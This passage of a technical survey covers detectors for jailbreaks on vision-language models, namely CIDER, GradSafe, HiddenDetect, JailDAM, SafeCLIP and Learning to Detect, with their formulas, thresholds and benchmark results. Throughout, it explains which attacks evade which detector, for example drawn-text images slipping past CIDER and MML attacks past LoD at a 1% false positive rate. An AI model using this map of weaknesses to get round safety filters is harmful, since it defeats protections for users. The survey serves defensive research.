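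They checked this by pairing each of 40 harmful requests with five optimised images and five ordinary photographs, which gave 200 pairs of each kind. For almost every request, the optimised images were more similar to the text than the photographs were. But similarity varied so much between requests that no single cut-off could separate the two kinds. The change in similarity after denoising separated them better, because it compares each image with itself.

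CIDER's rule uses the text and image encoders of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whichever model it protects:

flag if cos(E_text, E_original) − cos(E_text, E_denoised) > τ

The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps. CIDER runs it for 350 steps, checks the similarity after every 50, and flags the input if the similarity has fallen by more than τ at any check.

To set τ, the researchers paired harmful requests with ordinary photographs and chose the value that let 95% of the pairs pass. This calculation needs no attack data, but they chose 95% after comparing several pass rates on data that included attacks.

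The main test paired each of 160 harmful requests with each of the five optimised images, and CIDER caught 80% of the 800 pairs. It reduced the attacks' success rate from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. CIDER also caught 94% of attacks made with ImgJP, another method that optimises pixels. The same five images were used for all 160 requests, so they are very unlikely to have contained the meaning of each request. The encoder may instead have detected something more general, such as a resemblance to harmful language.

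The defence refuses flagged inputs. Xu and colleagues also tried giving the model the denoised image instead of refusing, which hardly affected its performance on ordinary tasks but made the defence much weaker. Denoising lowers the image's similarity to the request but doesn't reliably disable the attack.

The refusals lowered the models' performance by about 30% on MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images, even though the researchers had set the threshold τ so that CIDER let 95% of ordinary photographs pass. They attribute the drop to the policy of refusing outright, but the way they set τ may also have contributed. They paired the photographs with unrelated harmful requests, so denoising had little similarity to remove. MM-Vet's questions are about the picture, so denoising could blur relevant detail and lower the similarity as much as it does for an attack.

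### One rule, two attacks

The following example applies CIDER's rule to three inputs, with invented similarity values and a threshold of 0.03. The similarity value after denoising is the lowest CIDER finds.

| Image | Text | Similarity before | Similarity after | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a panda | Openly harmful request | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 | Pass |
| The same panda with optimised pixels | Openly harmful request | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 | Flag |
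| Harmful request drawn as words | Neutral instruction to complete the list | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Pass |

The optimised panda image fits the assumption. Its fine pixel pattern raises the image's similarity to the harmful text from 0.17 to 0.25. The denoiser removes most of that pattern, which lowers the similarity by 0.07, so CIDER flags the input.

The rule can miss the drawn words because denoising probably leaves such coarse letters intact, so the image's vector hardly changes. Even if the denoiser erased the words completely, the rule could still miss them because the text is neutral. CIDER would measure only how much less the image resembled a harmless instruction, which may be very little. Lowering τ to 0.005 would catch this input but also flag the ordinary panda.

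Xu and colleagues did not test CIDER on images containing written words. They say its effect on attacks without optimised pixels is uncertain, and suggest using character recognition for words in images. Gan and colleagues later found that CIDER missed nearly all FigStep attacks, which present harmful requests as text in an image.

The ordinary panda image passes even though its text is openly harmful, because the researchers set the threshold so that 95% of such pairs would pass. CIDER detects altered images, not harmful requests, so a text jailbreak with a blank image should pass too.

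### Assumptions in place of attack data

CIDER's only fitted number, τ, is set using unaltered photographs, so the method has almost no attack-specific parameters in the usual sense. However, the researchers studied optimised images, found that denoising lowered their similarity to harmful text, and chose to measure that drop. This choice makes the rule specific to one kind of attack, although a count of fitted parameters does not reflect it.

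CIDER was set up without ImgJP, so the 94% is a result on an unseen attack. But ImgJP also optimises pixels, so it satisfies the same assumption. The result is good evidence that CIDER works on other attacks that optimise pixels, but it doesn't show whether CIDER works on drawn words or split requests. Testing the assumption itself would require an attack that leaves a different trace.

The original tests covered different attacks. JailGuard was tested on images with adversarially optimised pixels and images of written words, but its developers had also tuned it on both. Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on images of written words, pictures of the harmful request's topic and openly harmful text, but not on optimised pixels. MirrorCheck's tests included no jailbreaks.

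A defender could combine detectors with different assumptions, for example CIDER for optimised pixels and character recognition for words drawn in the image, but their false alarms would add up. If two detectors each flag 5% of harmless inputs, together they flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same ones. Zhang and colleagues gave this as a reason for building one general detector instead of joining several specialised ones. A combination would also cover only the kinds of attack its developers thought of, and a request split between image and text could still pass both CIDER and character recognition.

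## 2024 and 2025: detectors that read gradients, hidden states and embeddings

JailGuard, ECSO, MirrorCheck and CIDER can catch an attack only if it leaves a trace in the input or the model's answers. But a model may answer a harmful request and still process it differently from a harmless one. GradSafe looks for this difference in the model's gradients, and HiddenDetect looks for it in the hidden states. JailDAM and SafeCLIP instead use embeddings, which are vectors that CLIP computes for images and texts so that matching ones lie close together.

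### Harm that appears inside the model but not in its answer

Some of the evidence for this approach comes from text models. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) used simple classifiers to study hidden states layer by layer. The early layers represented malicious and normal inputs differently. Safety training had linked this difference to words with a positive or negative tone in the middle layers, and later layers turned those words into the start of an answer or a refusal. Jailbreaks often disrupted this link but left the early difference intact. A detector that examines the right layers could therefore flag a jailbreak even if the model complies.

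Vision-language models also seem to detect harm in a request and comply anyway. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* reports that the models' harmful answers often contain safety warnings, even in implicit cases.

Unlike JailGuard, a detector that uses internal signals doesn't need the model to refuse anything, although it may still depend on the model's safety training.

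### GradSafe: the gradient for a compliant reply

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how a text model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to comply with a request. They reasoned that complying with a harmful request goes against the safety training, so the change should be similar for all harmful requests and different for harmless ones.

Setting up GradSafe takes two harmless and two harmful reference prompts:

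1. The developer pairs each prompt x with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss, which is lower the more probable the reply: g(x) = ∇(−log P("Sure" | x)).
2. The developer cuts this gradient into slices, one for each row and column of the model's parameter matrices. Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million slices.
3. For each slice j, the average over the two harmful prompts becomes the reference u_j.
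4. The developer calculates how much closer the harmful prompts are to the reference than the harmless ones:

gap_j = mean cos(g_j(harmful), u_j) − mean cos(g_j(harmless), u_j)

5. Only slices with a gap above 1 are kept, about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns.

Suppose the harmful prompts have an average similarity of 0.9 to the reference in one slice, and the harmless prompts −0.2. The gap is 1.1, so the slice is kept. If the harmless prompts averaged 0.6, the gap would be 0.3 and the slice would be discarded, because its gradients are similar for both kinds of prompt. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the gap can exceed 1 only if the harmless prompts have a negative average similarity, meaning their gradients point partly away from the reference.

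To check a new prompt, GradSafe computes its gradient for the reply "Sure" and averages the similarities over the set J of remaining slices:

s(x) = (1/|J|) × Σ_{j in J} cos(g_j(x), u_j)

GradSafe-Zero flags the prompt if s(x) exceeds 0.25. A second version, GradSafe-Adapt, uses the separate similarities as inputs to a classifier trained on labelled prompts.

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on Llama-2-7B with two sets of text prompts. ToxicChat contains real user prompts, some of them jailbreaks. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones worded to look harmful. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against TPR. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful prompts, which is 0.44 for XSTest.

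GradSafe-Zero scored 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest. Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 that Meta trained on about 10,000 labelled examples, scored 0.635 and 0.889. At the threshold of 0.25, GradSafe caught 67% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat, and a quarter of its flags were false alarms. On XSTest it caught 95%, but its precision of 86% implies that it also flagged about 32 of the 250 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 13%.

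These results are weaker evidence about jailbreak detection than the paper's title suggests. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and the harmful prompts in XSTest are plain harmful queries. The experiments did not include images.

Further tests support the explanation based on safety training. AUPRC on XSTest fell to 0.574, not far above guessing, with the version of Llama-2 that lacked this training. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered AUPRC only to 0.914, but replacing it with the neutral reply "I" lowered it to 0.687. A clear acceptance or refusal seems to involve the safety-related parameters, while a neutral opening does not.

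The choice of harmful reference prompts also matters. When Xie and colleagues drew two at random from a pool of ten, the average AUPRC was 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.932 when they used all ten. Changing the harmless prompts made almost no difference.

### HiddenDetect: refusal words in the middle layers

Yilei Jiang, Xinyan Gao and colleagues designed *HiddenDetect* for vision-language models. It needs no gradients. A language model normally multiplies only its final layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. HiddenDetect does this at every layer and measures how strongly the scores favour words associated with refusals.

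The developers collected a model's answers to harmful image-text requests and listed the words that often appeared in refusals. They then looked at the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer, added any new refusal-related ones, and repeated this until they found few more. The final list of 20 entries includes words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and words that describe the subject, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy". A harmless question about criminal law might therefore also raise the score.

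The refusal vector r has a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token. With h_l for the last position's hidden state at layer l and W for the unembedding matrix, the refusal signal at that layer is

F_l = cos(h_l W, r)

The developers chose the layers by running six harmful and six harmless example prompts and computing the difference between the two groups' average signals at each layer. They found the first and last layers where this difference was larger than in the model's final layer, and used those two and every layer between them. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, these were layers 16 to 29.

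HiddenDetect then adds up the signal over the chosen layers, from a to b, using the trapezoid rule for the area under a curve:

s = Σ_{l=a}^{b−1} (F_l + F_{l+1}) / 2

For example, hypothetical signals of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 at four layers give a score of 0.05, while a signal of 0.005 at all four layers gives 0.015. With a threshold of 0.03, HiddenDetect would flag only the first input.

The middle layers matter because the refusal signal often fades before the model answers. The signal was strong across the layers for plain harmful queries, with or without a matching picture, but it was weaker and peaked later for jailbreaks. Adding a generated picture to a jailbreak delayed the peak further, and attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. In the final layer, many harmful inputs scored lower than harmless ones, so a detector that used only this layer would miss them.

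Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on three models. For text they used XSTest and FigTxt, a set they made from FigStep's instructions and 300 harmless questions. For images they used MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, with MM-Vet as the harmless examples. The table gives the AUROC for each test and the averages for two other detectors:

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep images | HiddenDetect average | GradSafe average | JailGuard average |
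|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 | 0.755 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 | 0.738 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 | 0.684 |

HiddenDetect scored highest in every test, but it scored much lower on FigStep images and the deceptively worded questions in XSTest than on MM-SafetyBench. The tests included no images with optimised pixels. The only measure was AUROC, which doesn't show how many attacks HiddenDetect would catch at an FPR of 1%.

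Much of the detector's accuracy depends on which layers it uses. In a separate test, the AUROC for FigStep images was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502, about chance, with only the remaining layers. The developers also increased the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 10%. The model then refused 47 harmless requests that contained harmful-sounding words, up from 33, which suggests that these layers influence refusals.

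*Reading Scene States* (2026) adapted the method to Qwen3-VL-8B and two other models to compare plain harmful queries with six kinds of attack, layer by layer.

### JailDAM: a memory of unsafe concepts

GradSafe and HiddenDetect need white-box access to the model. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to also protect models available only through a company's interface. It runs CLIP separately from the model and compares the user's image and text with a list of unsafe concepts.

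Nian and colleagues got the list from GPT-4o by giving it the names of harmful categories from content policies and asking for short concepts associated with each. For privacy violations, these included "data breaches" and "phishing attempts". They used 40 concepts per category and stored each concept's CLIP vector in a memory P.

For a text or image with CLIP vector E, JailDAM computes

z = softmax(E Pᵀ / √d)

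where d is the length of the vector. Softmax turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1, so z describes how the input's similarity is spread over the concepts. JailDAM joins the results for text and image and passes them to an autoencoder D, trained only on harmless inputs. The score is the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between D(z) and z. A harmless picture of a kitchen may be somewhat close to "weapons" because of the knives, but if the training data contained similar pictures, the autoencoder should reconstruct its pattern well.

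JailDAM also changes its memory during use. When an input triggers an update, JailDAM finds the K concepts closest to the input's vector S and subtracts their weighted sum:

R = S − Σ_{i=1}^{K} w_i P_i

The closest concepts have the largest weights w_i, so the remainder R represents what the stored concepts do not explain. R replaces the concept that JailDAM has used least. The paper gives two different conditions for this replacement. In the formula, the similarity score to some concept must be high, but in the overview diagram, the update happens when similarity to the memory is low.

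Inputs aren't labeled during use, so both harmless inputs and attacks can change the memory. The updates also affect what the test results mean. For example, after JailDAM has processed some FigStep inputs, its memory may contain traces of them, so later FigStep inputs may not be completely new to it.

Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM on 528 jailbreaks from three collections and 218 harmless inputs from MM-Vet. The table shows the AUROC for JailDAM and the 7-billion-parameter versions of two other detectors:

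| Detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| GradSafe, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6 | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 |

The 0.577 for HiddenDetect on FigStep is far below the 0.846 in its own paper, and later tests conflict as well.

JailDAM's lead is less certain on JailBreakV-28K because Nian and colleagues report two AUROCs that should match, 0.947 in the main results and 0.873 in a separate test of the memory updates. The lower figure would put JailDAM behind GradSafe. In the separate test, the updates raised AUROC on JailBreakV-28K only from 0.853 to 0.873. They helped most on FigStep, where AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.945.

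The harmless inputs may also have made the test easier. According to *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026), JailDAM was trained on 80% of MM-Vet-v2 and tested on the rest. The harmless test inputs then closely resemble the training data, while the attacks come from other collections. Hua and colleagues found that JailDAM often flags harmless inputs of a kind it was not trained on.

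Nian and colleagues also built a defence, JailDAM-D, which adds a refusal instruction when JailDAM flags an input. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of MM-SafetyBench attacks that the model refused rose from 28% to 97%. On CogVLM, the defence stopped only 75% of the JailBreakV-28K attacks.

### SafeCLIP: CLIP's summary of the image

CLIP encodes an image as one summary vector for the whole picture and one vector for each patch. LLaVA uses only the patch vectors and discards the summary. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used the discarded vector to build SafeCLIP, described in *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*. SafeCLIP adds very little computation because the protected model has already run CLIP.

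SafeCLIP has eight categories: neutral, pornography, blood, guns, insulting gestures, knives, alcohol and cigarettes. The researchers wrote five short descriptions for each, such as "Weapon photo" or "Smoking content". SafeCLIP maps the image summary into the same space as CLIP's text vectors and calculates its cosine similarity to every description. With s_{c,k} for the similarity to description k of category c, the probability of category c is

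p(c) = (1/5) × Σ_{k=1}^{5} [ exp(100 s_{c,k}) / Σ_{c'} exp(100 s_{c',k}) ]

SafeCLIP flags the image if any category other than neutral has a probability above 0.6. The factor of 100 comes from CLIP's own training and turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. For example, if an image has a similarity of 0.25 to each gun description, 0.23 to each neutral one, and much less to all the others, the probability of "gun" is about 0.88, so SafeCLIP flags the image.

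When SafeCLIP flags an image, it adds an instruction for the model to check for harmful content and refuse if it finds any. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to describe about 16,000 toxic images and a set of neutral ones, and GPT-4o judged the descriptions. The defence success rate is the share of toxic images for which the model did not give a toxic description. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5 scored at most 3% in any category.

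In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report that SafeCLIP has a defence success rate of 66.9% and a false positive rate of 3.2%, and adds 7.2% to computing time, compared with 52.9%, 10.7% and 210% for ECSO. However, the two time figures are for different inputs. On neutral images, SafeCLIP added 7.2% and ECSO added 24.6%, a much smaller gap than the abstract suggests. On toxic images, ECSO added 210%, while SafeCLIP reduced the time by 5.7% because refusals are shorter than descriptions.

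Success varied from 56% for alcohol to 87% for pornography. Some failures occurred because the instruction didn't work, not because the detector missed the image. When Zhao and colleagues added the instruction to every request, without a detector, the success rate was 84.9%. So even perfect detection would probably have left about 15% of the toxic images undefended, and SafeCLIP's misses account for roughly another 18 percentage points. The instruction alone was not a usable defence, because the model also refused 87% of the neutral images.

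This test measured image moderation, not jailbreak detection, because the images were unaltered and the request was only to describe them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get harmful answers with images that look harmless, but they did not test such attacks. SafeCLIP also ignores the user's text, so it cannot distinguish a harmful request about a knife from a question about cooking. The 3.2% FPR does not reflect this problem because the test counts refusing to describe a picture of wine or a kitchen knife as a success.

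### Manual choices and attack data

None of the four detectors requires retraining the protected model, but people still had to choose what each one looks for:

| Detector | Main choices | Data used to build it |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe-Zero | The reply "Sure", four reference prompts, two thresholds | Fixed rule with a few reference examples, one of them a jailbreak |
| GradSafe-Adapt | The same reply and reference prompts | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts, including jailbreaks |
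| HiddenDetect | Refusal words, 12 prompts for choosing layers | Fixed rule with a few reference examples, including jailbreaks |
| JailDAM | Harmful categories, number of concepts | Harmless inputs, plus a list of harmful concepts |
| SafeCLIP | Eight categories, 40 descriptions, one threshold | Fixed rule with written descriptions and no example attacks |

JailDAM is an anomaly detector, but its concept list also gives it information about harmful topics that a detector trained only on harmless inputs would lack. Because the list covers topics rather than attack methods, it could help detect a new attack on a listed topic if CLIP can still recognise the topic in the image or text. CLIP might not recognise the topic of a request written in a visual cipher.

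Researchers disagree about whether HiddenDetect needs attack data. Liang and colleagues say that HiddenDetect and GradSafe-Zero do not rely on attack-specific training data. Nian and colleagues list HiddenDetect and GradSafe as needing harmful data. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists both as needing jailbreak data.

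The disagreement is over whether using a few reference examples counts as training on specific attacks. HiddenDetect has no trained parameters, but it chooses its layers using six harmful prompts, five of which are jailbreaks. Three have harmful words drawn in an image, in the formats of MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, and two are text jailbreaks that rely on urgency or role play. HiddenDetect's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of layers, so its results on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep are not results on unseen attacks.

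## August 2025 to January 2026: a detector trained without attack data

Learning to Detect (LoD), from Liang and colleagues at Renmin University of China and Alibaba, replaces HiddenDetect's hand-made word list and choice of layers with training. Its two components, a set of classifiers and an autoencoder, learn from harmless inputs and plain harmful queries, without any jailbreaks.

Liang and colleagues want the detector to learn to recognise harm rather than the features of known jailbreaks. They hope that even if an attack keeps a harmful input from triggering the model's refusal mechanism, the harm will still be detectable in at least one of the model's layers.

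### One classifier per layer

The harmful texts in the classifiers' 100 training pairs come from AdvBench, and the harmless ones come from GQA, a collection of questions about what a picture shows, such as whether a vehicle is tall. The image generator PixArt-Sigma produced the matching pictures for both kinds of text, so the classifiers can't succeed just by telling generated pictures from photographs.

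For each of these inputs, the developer takes the last position's hidden state h_l at every layer l and trains one linear classifier per layer:

C_l(h_l) = sigmoid(w_l · h_l + b_l), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The weights w_l and the constant b_l are the trained parameters. The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a weighted sum of 2 becomes 0.88 and a sum of −3 becomes 0.05. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the N training inputs, where the label y is 1 for harmful inputs and 0 for harmless ones:

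Loss_l = −(1/N) × Σ [ y log C_l(h_l) + (1 − y) log(1 − C_l(h_l)) ]

Liang and colleagues interpret C_l as the probability that the model considers the input unsafe at layer l. But the classifier shows only that the hidden state can be used to distinguish the two kinds of training input. The model itself may not use that difference.

With 200 training inputs and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state of a model like LLaVA, a linear classifier can nearly always fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy therefore has to be measured on new inputs, and the researchers set aside another 100 pairs for this. They keep only the layers whose classifiers are right at least 90% of the time on these pairs. The outputs of those classifiers form a vector S with one number per layer, so a detector for a 32-layer model takes at most 32 numbers as input instead of about 131,000.

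The classifiers exceed 90% accuracy as early as the fourth layer, while in text models this typically happens around the tenth. Liang and colleagues suggest that the picture helps the model represent harm earlier. Another possibility is that the early-layer classifiers are detecting a difference in form, since GQA's texts are short questions about a picture and AdvBench's are requests for help with some action. The validation pairs come from the same two collections, so high accuracy on them doesn't show which explanation is right. Tests on inputs from other collections are more informative.

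The researchers averaged the classifier outputs for several kinds of input. The averages for jailbreaks were clearly higher than those for harmless inputs at every stage, and mostly lower than those for plain harmful queries. The attacks apparently made the inputs look less harmful inside the model without making them look harmless.

### An autoencoder that knows only harmless inputs

A simple detector could now flag any input that gets a high value from one of the classifiers. Liang and colleagues argue that this ignores how the layers relate to each other. A value of 0.4 at one layer may be normal if the next layers return to 0.05, and suspicious if they don't.

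Their autoencoder is meant to learn such patterns. Its encoder has three layers and compresses S into a shorter vector, and its decoder mirrors the encoder and tries to rebuild S from the shorter vector. It is trained on 320 harmless inputs, with another 80 for validation, to make the rebuilt vector Ŝ as close to S as possible. The score of a new input is the error that remains:

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

The detector flags the input if δ is above a threshold τ. Because the compression can keep only patterns that were common in training, the autoencoder should rebuild a harmless input's vector well and a jailbreak's vector badly.

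The formula adds up the squared differences over all layers, but the published scores all stay below 1, which suggests that the software averages them. The ranking of inputs is the same either way. In the following example, with invented values, four layers have survived the selection and the score is the average:

| Input | Classifier outputs S | Rebuilt vector Ŝ | Score δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a street scene | 0.05, 0.02, 0.03, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.0002 |
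| Harmless request of an unusual kind | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.215 |
| Jailbreak | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.435 |

For the jailbreak, the squared differences are 0.25, 0.49, 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.435. The detector flags only the jailbreak at a threshold of 0.25, but also flags the unusual harmless request at 0.075. The researchers used thresholds close to these for LLaVA at different times, and the difference matters a great deal.

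LoD checks for unusual values only along directions already related to harm, unlike an anomaly detector that works directly on hidden states.

### Results on six unseen attacks

The main test in the January 2026 version covers LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and CogVLM. Its harmless inputs are 400 examples from MM-Vet-v2, a set of demanding questions about images. The researchers made harmful inputs by applying four attack methods (JOOD, MML, VAJM and UMK) to 400 harmful questions from MM-SafetyBench. They also used the datasets that came with two other attacks, HADES and FC-Attack. Neither MM-Vet-v2 nor any of the six attacks was used in training, so in this respect the test is harder than JailDAM's.

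LoD's average AUROC over the six attacks was 0.982 on LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM. The best of five other detectors averaged about 0.82, 0.94 and 0.83. LoD was also the fastest of the six detectors.

An earlier test from October 2025 used harmless inputs from the same collection and all of the attacks except FC-Attack. Liang and colleagues obtained these AUROCs, with the individual attacks shown for LLaVA:

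| Detector | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK | LLaVA average | Qwen2.5-VL average | CogVLM average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.512 | 0.496 | 0.441 | 0.920 | 0.360 | 0.546 | 0.439 | 0.576 |
| CIDER | 0.197 | 0.667 | 0.529 | 0.298 | 0.276 | 0.394 | 0.490 | 0.414 |
| JailGuard | 0.349 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.490 | 0.473 | 0.481 | 0.418 | 0.600 |
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.996 | 0.665 | 0.813 | 0.537 | 0.033 | 0.608 | 0.940 | 0.637 |
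| HiddenDetect | 0.325 | 0.909 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| LoD | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.968 |

On average, the three detectors that work without internal signals did little better than guessing, and they often did worse. CIDER's result is the most surprising, because VAJM optimises pixels and CIDER was designed to detect that kind of attack. Its AUROC of 0.298 means VAJM images usually lost less similarity under denoising than harmless ones did. One possible reason is CIDER's suspected trouble with questions about the picture itself. On Qwen2.5-VL, CIDER reached 0.711 against the same attack.

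GradSafe's results vary even more. It was nearly perfect on MML, better than LoD on all three models, but on LLaVA it ranked UMK attacks below harmless inputs almost every time (AUROC 0.033). This may be because UMK's optimisation already makes a compliant opening likely, so the gradient for the reply "Sure" no longer resembles that of a refused request. Reversing the sign of GradSafe's scores would make it excellent in this case, but nobody could know to do that before seeing the attack, and on Qwen2.5-VL it reached an AUROC of 0.943 on UMK without the reversal.

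LoD's main advantage is its worst-case performance, which matters more than the average to a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming. Its lowest AUROC in this test was 0.891, for MML on CogVLM. Every other detector fell below 0.6 on at least one combination of model and attack, although GradSafe never fell below 0.888 on Qwen2.5-VL.

The comparison calls for some caution because the researchers ran the other detectors themselves. They used layers 16 to 29 for HiddenDetect on LLaVA, as HiddenDetect's developers did, but only one layer on each of the other two models, which may have weakened it. The 400 attacked inputs are also not always independent. VAJM, for example, reuses an optimised image for many requests. This may be why MirrorCheck, which looks only at the image and its caption, scored 0.920 against VAJM on LLaVA and 0.326 on Qwen2.5-VL.

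### What the two components contribute

In October 2025, Liang and colleagues also removed parts of LoD to see how much each one mattered. Without the classifiers, the autoencoder received the raw hidden states of all layers, and the average AUROC was between 0.151 and 0.483 on the three models. These values are below 0.5, which means that this version tended to rate jailbreaks as more normal than harmless inputs. Raw hidden states reflect the subject, the wording, the style of the picture and much else, and 320 examples cannot cover what is normal in all these respects, so a harmless chart may look stranger than a jailbreak. Learning only from harmless inputs was not enough here, which is good evidence that the classifiers, and with them the plain harmful queries, account for most of LoD's performance.

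Another version kept the autoencoder but replaced the classifier outputs with HiddenDetect's refusal signals. Its AUROC in the January test was 0.811, compared with 0.982 for the complete detector, so the trained classifiers evidently capture information that a list of refusal words misses.

The case for the autoencoder is weaker. The researchers tested it by replacing it with a rule that flags an input if any layer's output exceeds that layer's threshold. They set each threshold so that 95% of held-out harmless inputs fell below it, and AUROC dropped to between 0.857 and 0.875. But this rule gives only a yes or a no. It also raises a false alarm whenever even one of the many layers is slightly too high, so its false positive rate must be at least 5% and is probably well above that. A fairer comparison would use an equally simple graded score, such as the average of all the classifier outputs.

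The researchers give a reason to expect simple thresholds to fail. At each layer, they measured how much the range of values for attacks overlaps the range for harmless inputs. The overlap averaged 41% to 44%, depending on the model. It was largest for JOOD, at 62% on LLaVA, and smallest for HADES, at 23%. But these ranges depend on the most extreme inputs in each group, so a few outliers can make the overlap look large.

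LoD has one other setting, the minimum accuracy a layer's classifier needs for the layer to be kept. Varying it from 80% to 99% had little effect, with average AUROC staying between 0.970 and 0.990. On CogVLM, the chosen value of 90% gave 0.971, while 95% gave 0.984. This is weak evidence that the researchers didn't tune the setting on the attacks, since they would have picked the better value if they had.

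### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

An AUROC of 0.98 suggests a detector that is almost finished. The results look different when only 1% of harmless inputs may be flagged. The table gives LoD's true positive rates under that condition in the January test:

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | 0.477 | 0.999 | 0.705 |
| JOOD | 0.443 | 0.815 | 0.767 |
| HADES | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
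| MML | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| VAJM | 0.797 | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| UMK | 0.223 | 0.790 | 0.895 |
| Average | 0.487 | 0.764 | 0.717 |

LoD missed more than half of the attacks on LLaVA on average, but it still beat the other detectors. The best of the others averaged 0.265 on LLaVA (HiddenDetect), 0.647 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.176 on CogVLM (both GradSafe). JailGuard and MirrorCheck detected almost none of the attacks.

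LoD did best on HADES and VAJM. VAJM attacks state the request openly, much like the plain harmful queries in the training data. LoD missed all of the MML attacks, which disguise the request.

How LoD can miss every MML attack and still have a high AUROC for it becomes clear from the scores themselves. Liang and colleagues published their ranges in October 2025. For LLaVA they were:

| Inputs | Kind | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
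|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOAT | harmless | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.102 |
| SEED-Bench | harmless | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
| MM-Vet-v2 | harmless | 0.000 | 0.107 | 0.747 |
| MML | attack | 0.443 | 0.480 | 0.536 |
| UMK | attack | 0.205 | 0.519 | 0.827 |
| JOOD | attack | 0.078 | 0.602 | 0.960 |
| VAJM | attack | 0.374 | 0.777 | 0.956 |
| HADES | attack | 0.245 | 0.897 | 0.967 |

The MML attacks all score between 0.443 and 0.536, with a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.085 for HADES and 0.238 for JOOD. The instructions that accompany MML's images are probably so similar across requests that the classifiers respond almost entirely to them rather than to the request itself.

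Because the band is so narrow, nearly the same harmless inputs score higher than each attack. An AUROC of 0.971 for MML means that, on average, about 2.9% of harmless inputs, or about 12 out of 400, score higher than an MML attack. A false positive rate of 1% allows only four false alarms, so the threshold has to be above the whole band, and LoD misses all the attacks. At a false positive rate of 4% or 5%, the threshold would fall to the lower end of the band or below it, and LoD would catch nearly all of them.

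By the same reasoning, LoD would start to catch most MML attacks only at a false positive rate of about 6% on Qwen2.5-VL, where the AUROC for MML was 0.936, and about 11% on CogVLM, where it was 0.891. JOOD attacks, by contrast, have scores ranging from 0.078 to 0.960, so some are easy to catch at any threshold and others look as harmless as an ordinary question. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch more of them gradually.

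LoD fails on MML attacks, but GradSafe detects many of them on some models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught all MML attacks on CogVLM, 48% on LLaVA and 10% on Qwen2.5-VL. Running both detectors would catch some of the attacks that LoD misses, but it would require GradSafe's gradient computation and could produce up to twice as many false alarms.

### Where the threshold comes from

An operator has to choose a threshold before the attacks arrive. In the January test, the researchers set it at the 90th percentile of the scores of about 100 MM-Vet-v2 inputs held out of the test set. This gave thresholds of 0.253 for LLaVA, 0.335 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.207 for CogVLM. At these thresholds, LoD's F1 averaged 0.949, 0.947 and 0.921 over the six attacks, in the same model order, and was at least 0.906 even on MML. The best averages among the other detectors were 0.652, 0.883 and 0.395.

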